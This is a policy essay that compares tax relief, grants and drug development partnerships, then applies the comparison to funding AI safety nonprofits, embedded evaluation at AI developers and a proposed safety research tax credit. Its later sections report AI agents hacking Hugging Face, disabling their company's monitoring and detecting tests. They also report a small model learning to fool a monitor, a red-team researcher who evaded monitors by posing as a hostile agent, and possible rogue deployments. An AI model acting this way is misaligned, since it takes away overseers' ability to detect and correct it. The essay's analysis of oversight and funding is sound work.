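Tax relief can beat a grant, but only if companies respond strongly. If 96% of claims are genuine, relief needs an elasticity of about 1.0 to match the favourable grant and about 0.4 to match the unfavourable one. Small firms probably respond strongly enough in ordinary research for relief to match either grant, even if a quarter of their claims are invalid, but large drug companies probably don't respond enough for it to match even the unfavourable one.

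The grant figures depend mainly on how much of the research would have happened anyway. That share is probably small for sleeping sickness, but it could be well above 50% for a malaria drug that Novartis already wanted to develop. A government can partly control the share by choosing which diseases its grants cover, but it has much less control over which companies claim a tax credit.

Both calculations measure research spending, which is useful only if the research itself is useful. Rao and Simcoe note that when scientists are scarce, a subsidy may raise their pay instead of producing more research. A large grant could have the same effect. Rao and Simcoe also point out that a tax credit can be worthwhile even if it adds less than a dollar of research for each dollar it costs the government, provided the research benefits enough other people. The same is true of grants, so this argument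 doesn't show which of the two a government should choose.

A partnership starts from a target product profile and negotiates access terms. The UK tax relief required neither, so a company could claim it for an HIV drug that African health ministries could never afford. If only half the research under a tax relief suited poor patients, its yield for them would be half the figure in the table.

### Moran's case for funding partnerships

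In 2005 many officials wanted to bring large drug companies back to neglected diseases with billion-dollar incentives, such as transferable patents or promises to buy a future drug. Moran argued that governments should fund partnerships instead.

The argument begins with the claim that large companies had already returned to neglected disease research, though governments had offered hardly any significant new incentives. At the end of 2004, large companies were working on 32 of the 63 drug projects under way, and GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, AstraZeneca and Sanofi-Aventis did most of that work. Companies had also set up neglected disease institutes that employed more than 200 scientists. The UK's vaccine tax relief had begun in 2003, but it was too small and too recent to explain their return.

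Moran then argues that these companies were not looking for profits from poor patients. They told the researchers that they wanted to protect their reputations, meet ethical obligations and build a presence in developing countries. Companies have an obvious reason to say this in an interview, but these companies had also agreed to supply the finished drugs without profit, and few of the diseases offered enough sales to be worth the effort.

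The companies had moved from late-stage development to drug discovery, which costs less and which they do well. They relied on partnerships to help pay for trials, find patients and share the risk of testing drugs on children or pregnant women. Two-thirds of the partnerships' research spending since 2000 had gone to companies, split almost equally between large and small ones. A grant to a partnership was therefore also a way to keep companies involved.

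Moran adds that companies working with partnerships got better results than companies or public bodies working alone. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on a small set of past projects that may have favoured the partnerships. But the later record, including fexinidazole and Coartem Dispersible, is consistent with the claim.

Moran therefore concluded that a new commercial incentive for large companies could do harm. If a company is already developing a malaria drug at no profit, a billion-dollar reward may only make the same project profitable. Unlike large companies, small firms did respond to modest commercial returns, so Moran suggested that governments might aim any new incentives at them, perhaps on condition that they work with a partner.

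This argument was strong in 2005, and the evidence since then supports the part about small firms. Its weakness is that a company that works on malaria to protect its reputation can stop when public pressure moves to another subject. DNDi now reports that many large companies have left infectious disease research. Moran's policy addresses this only by giving partnerships enough money to remain attractive to companies, which has become harder as donors withdraw.

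The supporters of HR 3156 held nearly the same belief, that companies do this work without expecting a profit, but concluded that reducing a company's loss would lead it to do more. The UK's experience doesn't refute them, because the UK relief was worth only 15p in the pound on top of ordinary deductions, compared with 50 cents in the dollar under HR 3156. But if companies are limited by how many scientists they are willing to spare, even a large credit would mostly pay for work they had already planned.

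### The case for tax relief

The best argument for a tax credit is that no official has to choose a project. Grant-makers can only support organizations and ideas they know about, and the TB Alliance and a firm with an unusual approach to tuberculosis may never have heard of each other. With a credit, the firm can start work without persuading a committee first. Aarthi Rao thinks this makes credits useful when a government can't specify the product it wants or identify who is likely to invent it.

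In practice, officials still make the most important choice, because they have to list the eligible diseases. Companies then choose among those diseases, and they have a reason to pick the one with the best market. The list in HR 3156 included both malaria and yaws, and a company would have had much more reason to work on malaria than on yaws.

Tax relief is also cheap to administer. Companies claimed the UK relief on the same return as their other research relief, and the government expected to save almost nothing in administration by abolishing it. A partnership, by contrast, has to write applications and reports for each donor. But simple claims also make a relief easy to abuse, and checking them carefully uses up some of the savings. According to BDO, HMRC has had to add 300 staff to check research claims in general.

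Any eligible firm can claim tax relief, with no competition and no deadline, but many don't. Appelt and colleagues found that in the average country and industry, fewer than half of the firms that did research received tax relief for it. Rao reports that about one in five American drug companies that filed a tax return in 2005 claimed the general research credit. Finance managers have to know about the relief, plan around it and wait for the money, which is easier in a company with a tax department.

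Another advantage of a tax credit is that it can be permanent, which gives a company a reason to keep its malaria chemists. A prize or purchase guarantee ends when somebody wins it, and a grant ends after a few years. The UK relief lasted 14 years, longer than most grants. But the government changed the rate twice for small firms and then withdrew the relief from them, so a small firm that started a ten-year project in 2003 would have lost the relief before the project finished.

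As the subsidy rises, a company has less of its own money at stake in its projects and so less reason to drop the bad ones. The company in HMRC's malaria example bore 47.5p of every pound it spent. Under HR 3156 it would have borne only 15 cents of each dollar, and a manager who was fond of a failing compound could have kept it going fairly cheaply.

### Combining the two

Governments can use tax relief for companies to support nonprofit research too. Until August 2008, British companies could claim the vaccine relief on money they gave to a charity, university or scientific research organization for eligible research. If a company gave £1 million to a charity for a malaria project, the extra deduction saved it £150,000 in tax. The charity could choose and run the research, while the company paid most of the cost.

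The result still depends on whether the company would have given the money anyway. If the relief persuaded it to give £1 million instead of £900,000, the government paid £150,000 for an extra £100,000 of research, or 67p of research per pound of relief. If the company would have given the full amount without any relief, the government got nothing for its £150,000. Relief for gifts therefore still has the additionality problem, but the money goes to an organization that has no reason to prefer the most profitable disease.

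To stop companies from being paid twice, the UK's *Finance Act 2002* also excluded research that somebody else was subsidizing and work that a company did under contract for others. A contractor that MMV paid to run a trial, for example, could not also claim the relief on that work. This rule is sensible, but a badly drafted version could discourage partnerships by denying a company relief on a whole project because a donor paid for a small part of it.

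HR 3156 would have connected the two approaches by attaching a simple access term, a licence condition, to a tax credit. Aarthi Rao thought companies would accept the condition for charitable work but not for a disease such as Chagas, where they might hope to earn something in middle-income countries. Rao proposed instead letting companies keep their rights in richer markets and requiring affordable prices in poorer ones. Partnerships already negotiate terms like these, but a government would have to write them into tax law, where the same wording would apply to every company and drug.

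The evidence on elasticities favours a narrower scheme that combines tax relief with partnerships. A government could offer small firms a payable credit for work on a partnership's project, on condition that they accept the partnership's access terms. The money would go to the firms most likely to respond, and the partnership could confirm that the research was real and that patients needed it. But tax relief would lose much of its appeal, because firms would again need approval before they could claim. If the partnership has to approve each project, the government could instead give it the money to pay the firms directly.

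## AI safety nonprofits compared with drug partnerships part by part

A government that would rather fund nonprofits than refund companies needs nonprofits that can use its money well. For neglected diseases, it can choose among about a dozen PDPs, and the largest have more than 20 years of results. AI safety organizations are younger and mostly smaller. Several of the best known spend much of their time checking what companies have built, which DNDi and MMV don't do.

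### The organizations in late 2026

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It tries to find out whether the companies building the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as leaders and a policy team. METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total, about $15 million, is well under a third of DNDi's income in 2025.

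The nonprofit Redwood Research develops methods for others to use. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes Redwood's main idea, AI control, in which a developer assumes that its own model may be working against it and designs safeguards that would work even then. Redwood also advises governments, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

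Transluce, another nonprofit, researches how models behave and builds open tools for studying them. The founders of the newer Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) come from cryptography and other fields. They want to design AI systems whose safety people can analyse in advance, because testing can find faults but can't show that none are left. Other nonprofits include FAR.AI in California and LawZero in Montreal, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025.

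Some organizations that do similar work are companies. Accenture, a large consulting firm, has started evaluating Anthropic's models, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire's owners had accepted, any donor who had paid for its early research would have helped to build a department of OpenAI. Nobody can buy DNDi this way because it is a nonprofit, although nonprofit status isn't a perfect safeguard, since OpenAI also began as a nonprofit.

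AI safety nonprofits mostly do their own experiments. METR's researchers, for example, write the test tasks, run them on the models and publish what they find. At DNDi, contractors did the laboratory work on acoziborole, so two managers could oversee 17 research groups. METR therefore looks more like a small research institute than a PDP.

The donor Coefficient Giving has taken on part of the organizing role. Its *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects aimed at "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The Rockefeller Foundation did something similar for tuberculosis in 2000, when it helped set up the TB Alliance.

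### Who pays

Coefficient Giving also supports Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, worth $34.6 million in total, about two-thirds of which came from a single grant in October 2026. Lists like this can't be used to work out one donor's share of all AI safety funding, whereas G-FINDER can be used to do this for PDPs. But Redwood and Epoch would probably both have to shrink quickly if Coefficient Giving lost interest, much as many PDPs would without the Gates Foundation.

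METR has a wider range of donors. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that also backed work at the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its later supporters include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, traders at the firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

METR takes no money from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free access to their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in a forum post that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of these companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all such gifts. DNDi, by contrast, accepts some money from its company partners. METR's rule protects its reputation but excludes some of the people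 most likely to give to AI safety.

Much of the new money for this field is likely to come from AI fortunes. According to Stan, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects these fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. His estimate depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that even donors who don't work for these companies, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth in AI. If such donors lost 80% of their wealth and cut their grants in proportion, a nonprofit that gets 60% of its budget from them would lose 48% of its budget.

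One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might be fine, because funding would be much less valuable in such a world. That is partly right, since a crash would probably slow the development of dangerous systems, whereas malaria is just as harmful when the Gates Foundation has less money. But a crash could come while companies were still using powerful models, and the researchers would have found other jobs by the time donors recovered.

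Public money would make this income steadier. The AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from the government and several partners, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. It pays for outside research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Britain alone gave PDPs more than £15 million in 2023. The Alignment Project funds separate research projects, so, like earmarked funding for a PDP, it doesn't give an organization money to keep a team together between grants.

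Companies are offering much larger sums. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI from inside the companies that build it. Spread evenly, the combined total would be at least $400 million a year, compared with roughly $300 million for all PDPs in 2023. But about half would come from Anthropic, which the evaluators are supposed to check. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

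### What outsiders need from a developer

In summer 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders could not have caught the problem with the usual tests, because those take place shortly before a model's release and the problem began much earlier.

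Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for giving outside evaluators access sooner. A model can do serious harm inside the company before its public release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent. And models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

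Outside groups therefore need unreleased models, their training records, and conversations with the people who trained them. They also need computing power, which some companies donate. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose files anyone can download. That helps a small project, but a group studying the newest private models also needs the developer's permission. It needs that permission repeatedly because studying last year's model may reveal little about this year's, whereas MMV can keep testing the same compound for ten years.

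Until recently, AI companies had final approval over what outside assessors published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated anything they learned from an unreleased model as confidential. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing.

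Anthropic then changed its terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto its reports.

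OpenAI followed a month later. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in even more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
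| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
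| Other terms | No veto over publication | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. METR can decide what to look for in that run. Goodfire's main readers, by contrast, will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

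Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

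Transluce got some useful protections. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. OpenAI pays for the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

Redactions can remove most of what makes a report convincing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the gaps they left, but it could not publish the missing evidence.

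A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic to explain the missing information. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, answered that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. DNDi's contracts have blanks too, but a health ministry can still see whether a drug arrived and what it costs. METR's product is the report itself, so leaving out evidence makes the product incomplete.

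A PDP's access terms mainly bind the company, while the agreements with AI developers mostly restrict what the nonprofit may see, whom it may question and what it may publish. If a drug company withdraws, a good PDP contract lets the partnership continue with somebody else. But when Transluce's six weeks are over, it can't continue its work by taking OpenAI's internal model to another company.

### A target profile for a safety method

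DNDi could write a target product profile for sleeping sickness because doctors broadly agreed on what a cure was. Some safety methods have goals that are nearly as clear. For example, a monitor is a program that watches AI agents and alerts a person when one tries to disable a safeguard or hide what it is doing. Companies need monitors now. Redwood has published an article about OpenAI's agents repeatedly disabling the company's monitoring.

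METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that shows what a profile might require. A METR researcher worked inside the company, played a hostile AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An AI agent's closest equivalent to these notes is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A useful monitor should therefore read the chain of thought as well as the actions.

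The figures in this example profile are invented.

| Requirement | Ideal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Every agent in the company | Agents that can reach training code or security systems |
| What it reads | Actions and reasoning, but still works from actions alone | Actions and reasoning |
| Attacks caught | 99% | 90% |
| False alarms | 1 in 10,000 sessions | 1 in 1,000 sessions |
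| Speed | Before the action takes effect | Within ten minutes |
| Extra computing cost | 1% | 5% |
| After a new model arrives | Meets the same standard without changes | Passes a new test before the company uses the model |
| Terms of use | Free to every developer | Free to every developer |

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and in 20 of them an agent tries to get around a safeguard. An acceptable monitor catches 18 of the 20 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 170 hours of review a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. The ideal monitor misses one attempt every five days and needs only two or three reviewers. A team that tried only to catch more attacks might produce a monitor that flagged 1% of all sessions. The company would need more than 200 reviewers and would probably turn the monitor off.

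The profile's target figures also determine how large a test has to be. By the rule of thumb applied to acoziborole's side effects, a monitor that catches all of *n* test attacks could still miss about 3/*n* of such attacks in general. Testers would need 30 attacks without a miss to support the acceptable figure of 90%, and 300 to support the ideal of 99%. Even the larger test would be small by the standards of drug trials, and it could finish in weeks.

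But a result from such a trial doesn't last. METR reports that a small model, trained directly against a monitor based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, learned to fool it, although GPT-4o is probably about 25 times larger. Malaria parasites took years to become resistant to artemisinins, but an AI model can learn to evade a monitor in a single training run, even if nobody intends it, when the training rewards behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag. The test attacks may also be easier to spot than those a more capable model would invent. The profile therefore requires a new test for each model.

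A funder could use this profile the way DNDi uses its own. It could pay five teams to build monitors, test all five against the same attacks and drop the ones that raise too many false alarms. Companies would have to help set the limits on cost and speed, since outsiders don't know how many sessions they run. The agreement between OpenAI and Apollo already resembles a profile in that it sets out in advance four claims for Apollo to test, including that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", but a profile would also specify how often it must be detected.

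Nobody can yet write a similar profile for a method that makes a model's goals good. Testers can count the attacks that a monitor catches, but they can't see goals directly, and a model may behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. RESI lists precise definitions of safety objectives among the results it hopes to produce, so a profile would come at the end of its kind of research. Donors who want this work have to judge the people doing it and pay for it with core funding, as some PDP donors do for discovery.

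### Who uses the results

No regulator has to approve a safety method, and a nonprofit doesn't need a factory to make one, so a good idea can spread quickly. METR developed an early version of a policy under which a company adds safeguards as its models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. AI companies and other researchers have built on Redwood's work on AI control. The AI Security Institute used examples of bad model behaviour collected by METR to test how reliably different monitors detect such behaviour.

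Sometimes a developer responds within weeks. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published a second review alongside the first because it expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

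The developer still decides whether to follow the advice. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review how it had tested them for dangerous uses. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Funders could ask every developer to publish the same information. They would learn far more from it than from counting a nonprofit's papers, and it would be the closest equivalent to the registrations that PDP evaluators count. They would also want to know how many agents a monitor covers and whether it has ever caught a real problem.

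Safety results go out of date much faster than drugs. Most of the tasks in METR's original test of AI abilities take a person eight hours or less. By late 2025 the best models could complete many of them, so METR had to build longer ones. In the title of a later article, METR said that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Its reports can also be late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but covered models from 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

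A safety method that costs $5 million and stays useful for two years costs as much per year of use as a $50 million drug that stays useful for 20. Because safety methods need replacing more often, most of a donor's money has to go toward keeping a team working from one model to the next. Core funding is helpful for a PDP, and it is probably essential for an organization like METR.

### Where the drug model fits

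METR's work across companies is the best evidence that the partnership model can transfer to AI safety. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

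None of the four companies could have produced this report alone, because its rivals would not have shared their secrets with it. DNDi played a similar neutral role when eight drug companies agreed to search their compound libraries on its behalf. A neutral nonprofit can also share a method with everyone, while a developer that invents a better monitor may prefer to keep it private.

Companies have already accepted most of what a PDP would ask for at the start of a project. They provide models, computing power and staff time, often for free, and in about a year they went from approving every publication to only requesting redactions. Developers also want some of the results for their own use, while Sanofi had little use of its own for a sleeping sickness drug. The work is also cheap, since the $213 million that a PDP might spend on one new molecule would fund METR's three programmes for about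 14 years at the 2025 figures.

### Where it doesn't fit

An outside group works with whatever model the company lets it see, for as long as the company agrees, and it can seldom repeat the company's largest experiments. OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss tests instead of running their own because few organizations apart from the big AI companies have the equipment and skills. When a partner leaves, DNDi can hire a contract laboratory, while a safety group can switch to models that anyone can download. Those models are a real alternative for research on monitors, but studying them won't show what is happening inside OpenAI.

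Pay is a bigger difficulty for AI safety nonprofits than for PDPs, though PDPs also tend to pay less than companies. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that fundraising limits its hiring because those companies' pay has risen so steeply. A nonprofit programme with $5 million a year can employ 16 researchers at $300,000 each, but only five if it has to match offers of $1 million. Many people accept less for work they believe in, and METR has recruited a senior economist who previously worked at OpenAI. But if a government doubled its grants, much of the money might go into higher salaries for the same people.

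The most serious difference is that a company can be both a safety group's partner and the subject of its investigation. METR has disclosed how this affected its report on the four companies. It let any of them leave the project without the public finding out, didn't push back on most redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it stands by its findings.

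METR also said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured organization would be unlikely to do. Still, an evaluator may be frank about small faults and cautious about one that could end its access. A PDP has a milder version of this problem, but its drug has to cure patients in a trial, and a regulator reviews the data. When METR judges a company's safety, few others can see enough evidence to tell whether it was too lenient.

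These objections apply much more to assessing companies than to inventing methods for them. A nonprofit that builds a monitor wants the developer to use it, and both gain if it works, so a PDP is a good pattern for that job. A nonprofit that decides whether a developer is safe is more like a bank examiner. Grants can pay its staff so that it doesn't need company money, but they can't give it access to the company or stop the company from deleting evidence. It would need legal powers to do that, which no PDP has had to ask for.

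Redwood and METR do both jobs. Redwood has advised Anthropic and investigated OpenAI, and METR tests monitors and assesses the companies that run them. The same few experts are good at both, so separating the jobs completely would waste their skills. A government could still fund the jobs separately and bar a group from assessing a developer that is currently using the group's method.

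## Tax subsidies for safety research at frontier developers

A nonprofit with a government grant still needs a developer's permission to study the developer's newest models. A tax credit for safety research would avoid this problem by paying developers to do the research themselves. Tax rules already subsidize research at these companies, but they don't distinguish between work that makes models safer and work that makes them more powerful.

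### What developers already get

American companies can deduct research costs from their income and also claim a credit. *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains that since July 2025 companies have been able to deduct all domestic research costs in the year they pay them. Before that, they had to spread the deduction over five years. Congress's Joint Economic Committee lists the immediate deduction as permanent, along with similar treatment for equipment. At the 21% federal tax rate, a profitable company saves $21 million on $100 million of research under either rule. Spread over five equal yearly instalments, that saving would be worth about $17.4 million at a 10.5% cost of capital, so the immediate deduction is worth about $3.6 million more to the company.

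The research credit is worth up to 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method. Only 65% of what a company pays outside contractors counts. A developer therefore gets a smaller credit for hiring an outside group to test a model than for giving the same work to its own staff.

The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has given most companies a 20% research credit since April 2024. The credit is taxable, so it is worth 15p per pound spent on research to a company that pays tax at the main rate of 25%. A company with no tax to pay can usually take the credit in cash.

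These reliefs cut the cost of all research by about the same proportion, so they give a research director no reason to move people or computers from capability research to safety research.

For AI companies, the main dispute over the American credit concerns rented computers. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports, from audited accounts obtained by Zitron, that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. The *Financial Times* verified the documents, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Zitron believes that most of the Microsoft money paid for training models. A company can claim the credit for renting computers only if someone else owns and runs them, they are off its premises, and it is not their "primary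 user". The Treasury wrote this last condition to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves, and The Tax Adviser notes that nobody has revised the rule since. The condition can exclude a developer that reserves a whole block of a cloud provider's data center.

OpenAI asked the Treasury to change the rule in June 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request, on the grounds that a customer with exclusive use of some machines still doesn't own them. A 14% credit on half of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have come to about $740 million.

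OpenAI has also asked the US government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and parts of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

Both changes would make computing cheaper for every purpose, which could help or harm safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that compete to build a dangerous technology. When the competitors in the model are identical, cheaper computing increases safety only if spending more on everything would improve safety faster than performance. If doubling spending on both safety and performance made models 60% more capable but their safeguards only 40% better, cheaper computing would leave the public less safe. If the two percentages were reversed, even a tax break for data centers would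 help. A credit for safety research alone doesn't depend on this condition in the same way, because it makes safety cheaper relative to everything else.

### Companies with no tax to reduce

An ordinary tax credit would do little for a company that is losing money, as with HR 3156, the American bill on neglected diseases. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

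Anthropic is closer to making a steady profit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's securities filings that it had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its operating loss for the first nine months of the year was about $1.26 billion on revenue of $33 billion.

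Anthropic's headline losses are much larger and are a poor guide to its tax. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 came mainly from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares. Taxable profit is also calculated differently from the profit reported to investors. A company can deduct spending on research and equipment immediately, so while it is growing fast it may report a profit to investors and still owe no tax.

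American companies can save unused research credits for up to 20 years, but the credits lose value over that time. Google and Meta are very profitable and could use theirs immediately, so an ordinary credit would help OpenAI's richest competitors most.

Congress could solve this by paying the credit in cash, or by letting a company sell it to another company that owes tax. If a buyer paid 90 cents per dollar of credit, the developer would receive 22.5 cents per dollar of research and the buyer would keep the other 2.5 cents. Cash would waste less, but members of Congress would have to defend sending it to some of the most valuable companies in the world.

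### Proposals for a safety credit

The most detailed proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would give companies a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and handles the risks of its models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit and could consult other agencies on the definitions. The credit would expire after ten years.

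Axios (2025) reported that the group planned to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget bill. The law Congress passed in July contained the immediate deduction for research but no safety credit.

The duty to publish is the best part of the proposal because it would let rival developers use research the public had helped pay for. It serves much the same purpose as the access terms in a drug partnership's contracts, although companies could redact findings for security reasons. The requirement to have a safety policy would change less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies, according to *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's explanation of the proposal.

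Haykel imagines a developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. Matrix could treat 25% of its research spending, or $10 million, as tax-exempt income. At a 21% tax rate, that exemption saves only $2.1 million, about 5% of what the research cost. Haykel offers the exemption as just one way to apply the credit, but a true 25% credit would save the full $10 million, nearly five times as much.

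The example also applies the 25% credit to all of Matrix's research spending. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would get a $10 million credit for spending $1 million more. It could profit by spending unevenly. If it spent $40 million in each of two years, it would get no credit in the second year, because its spending had not risen. If it spent the same total as $30 million and then $50 million, it would get $12.5 million.

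Congress could instead pay the credit only on the increase in spending over the previous year. But an extra dollar spent this year would raise next year's baseline by a dollar, so Matrix would gain 25 cents in credit now and lose 25 cents a year later. At a 10.5% cost of capital, the net gain has a present value of 2.4 cents.

Fast growth makes last year's spending a poor baseline. OpenAI's research spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. If a company growing at that rate spent $100 million on safety research one year, it would spend $246 million the next just by keeping safety's share of the budget constant. It could claim a credit of $36 million on the increase or $61 million on the total without making safety a higher priority. A baseline set as a share of the research budget, such as 5%, would be better, but a company at 1% would have to spend five times as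 much on safety before it received any credit.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They propose a broader scheme that would combine a research credit with tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products, and would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) gives the example of a 10% credit for businesses that buy from certified developers, which would also give foreign companies that wanted American customers a reason to get certified.

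*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) describes an earlier draft that would rely on the IRS, which already examines research claims in other industries, to review claims. Companies would have to document their safety work in detail, and reviewers could also use benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models.

### What counts as safety research

Arbel says the most serious objection to a subsidy is that safety research is hard to separate from ordinary development. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. The examples below range from work a developer would almost certainly do without a subsidy to work it might never do without one.

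| Work | Who benefits | Would the developer do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an agent from deleting customers' files | Customers | Almost certainly |
| Protecting a model from theft | The company and the public | Mostly |
| Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Mainly the public | Partly, to avoid scandal and regulation |
| Finding out whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test | Customers and the public | Partly |
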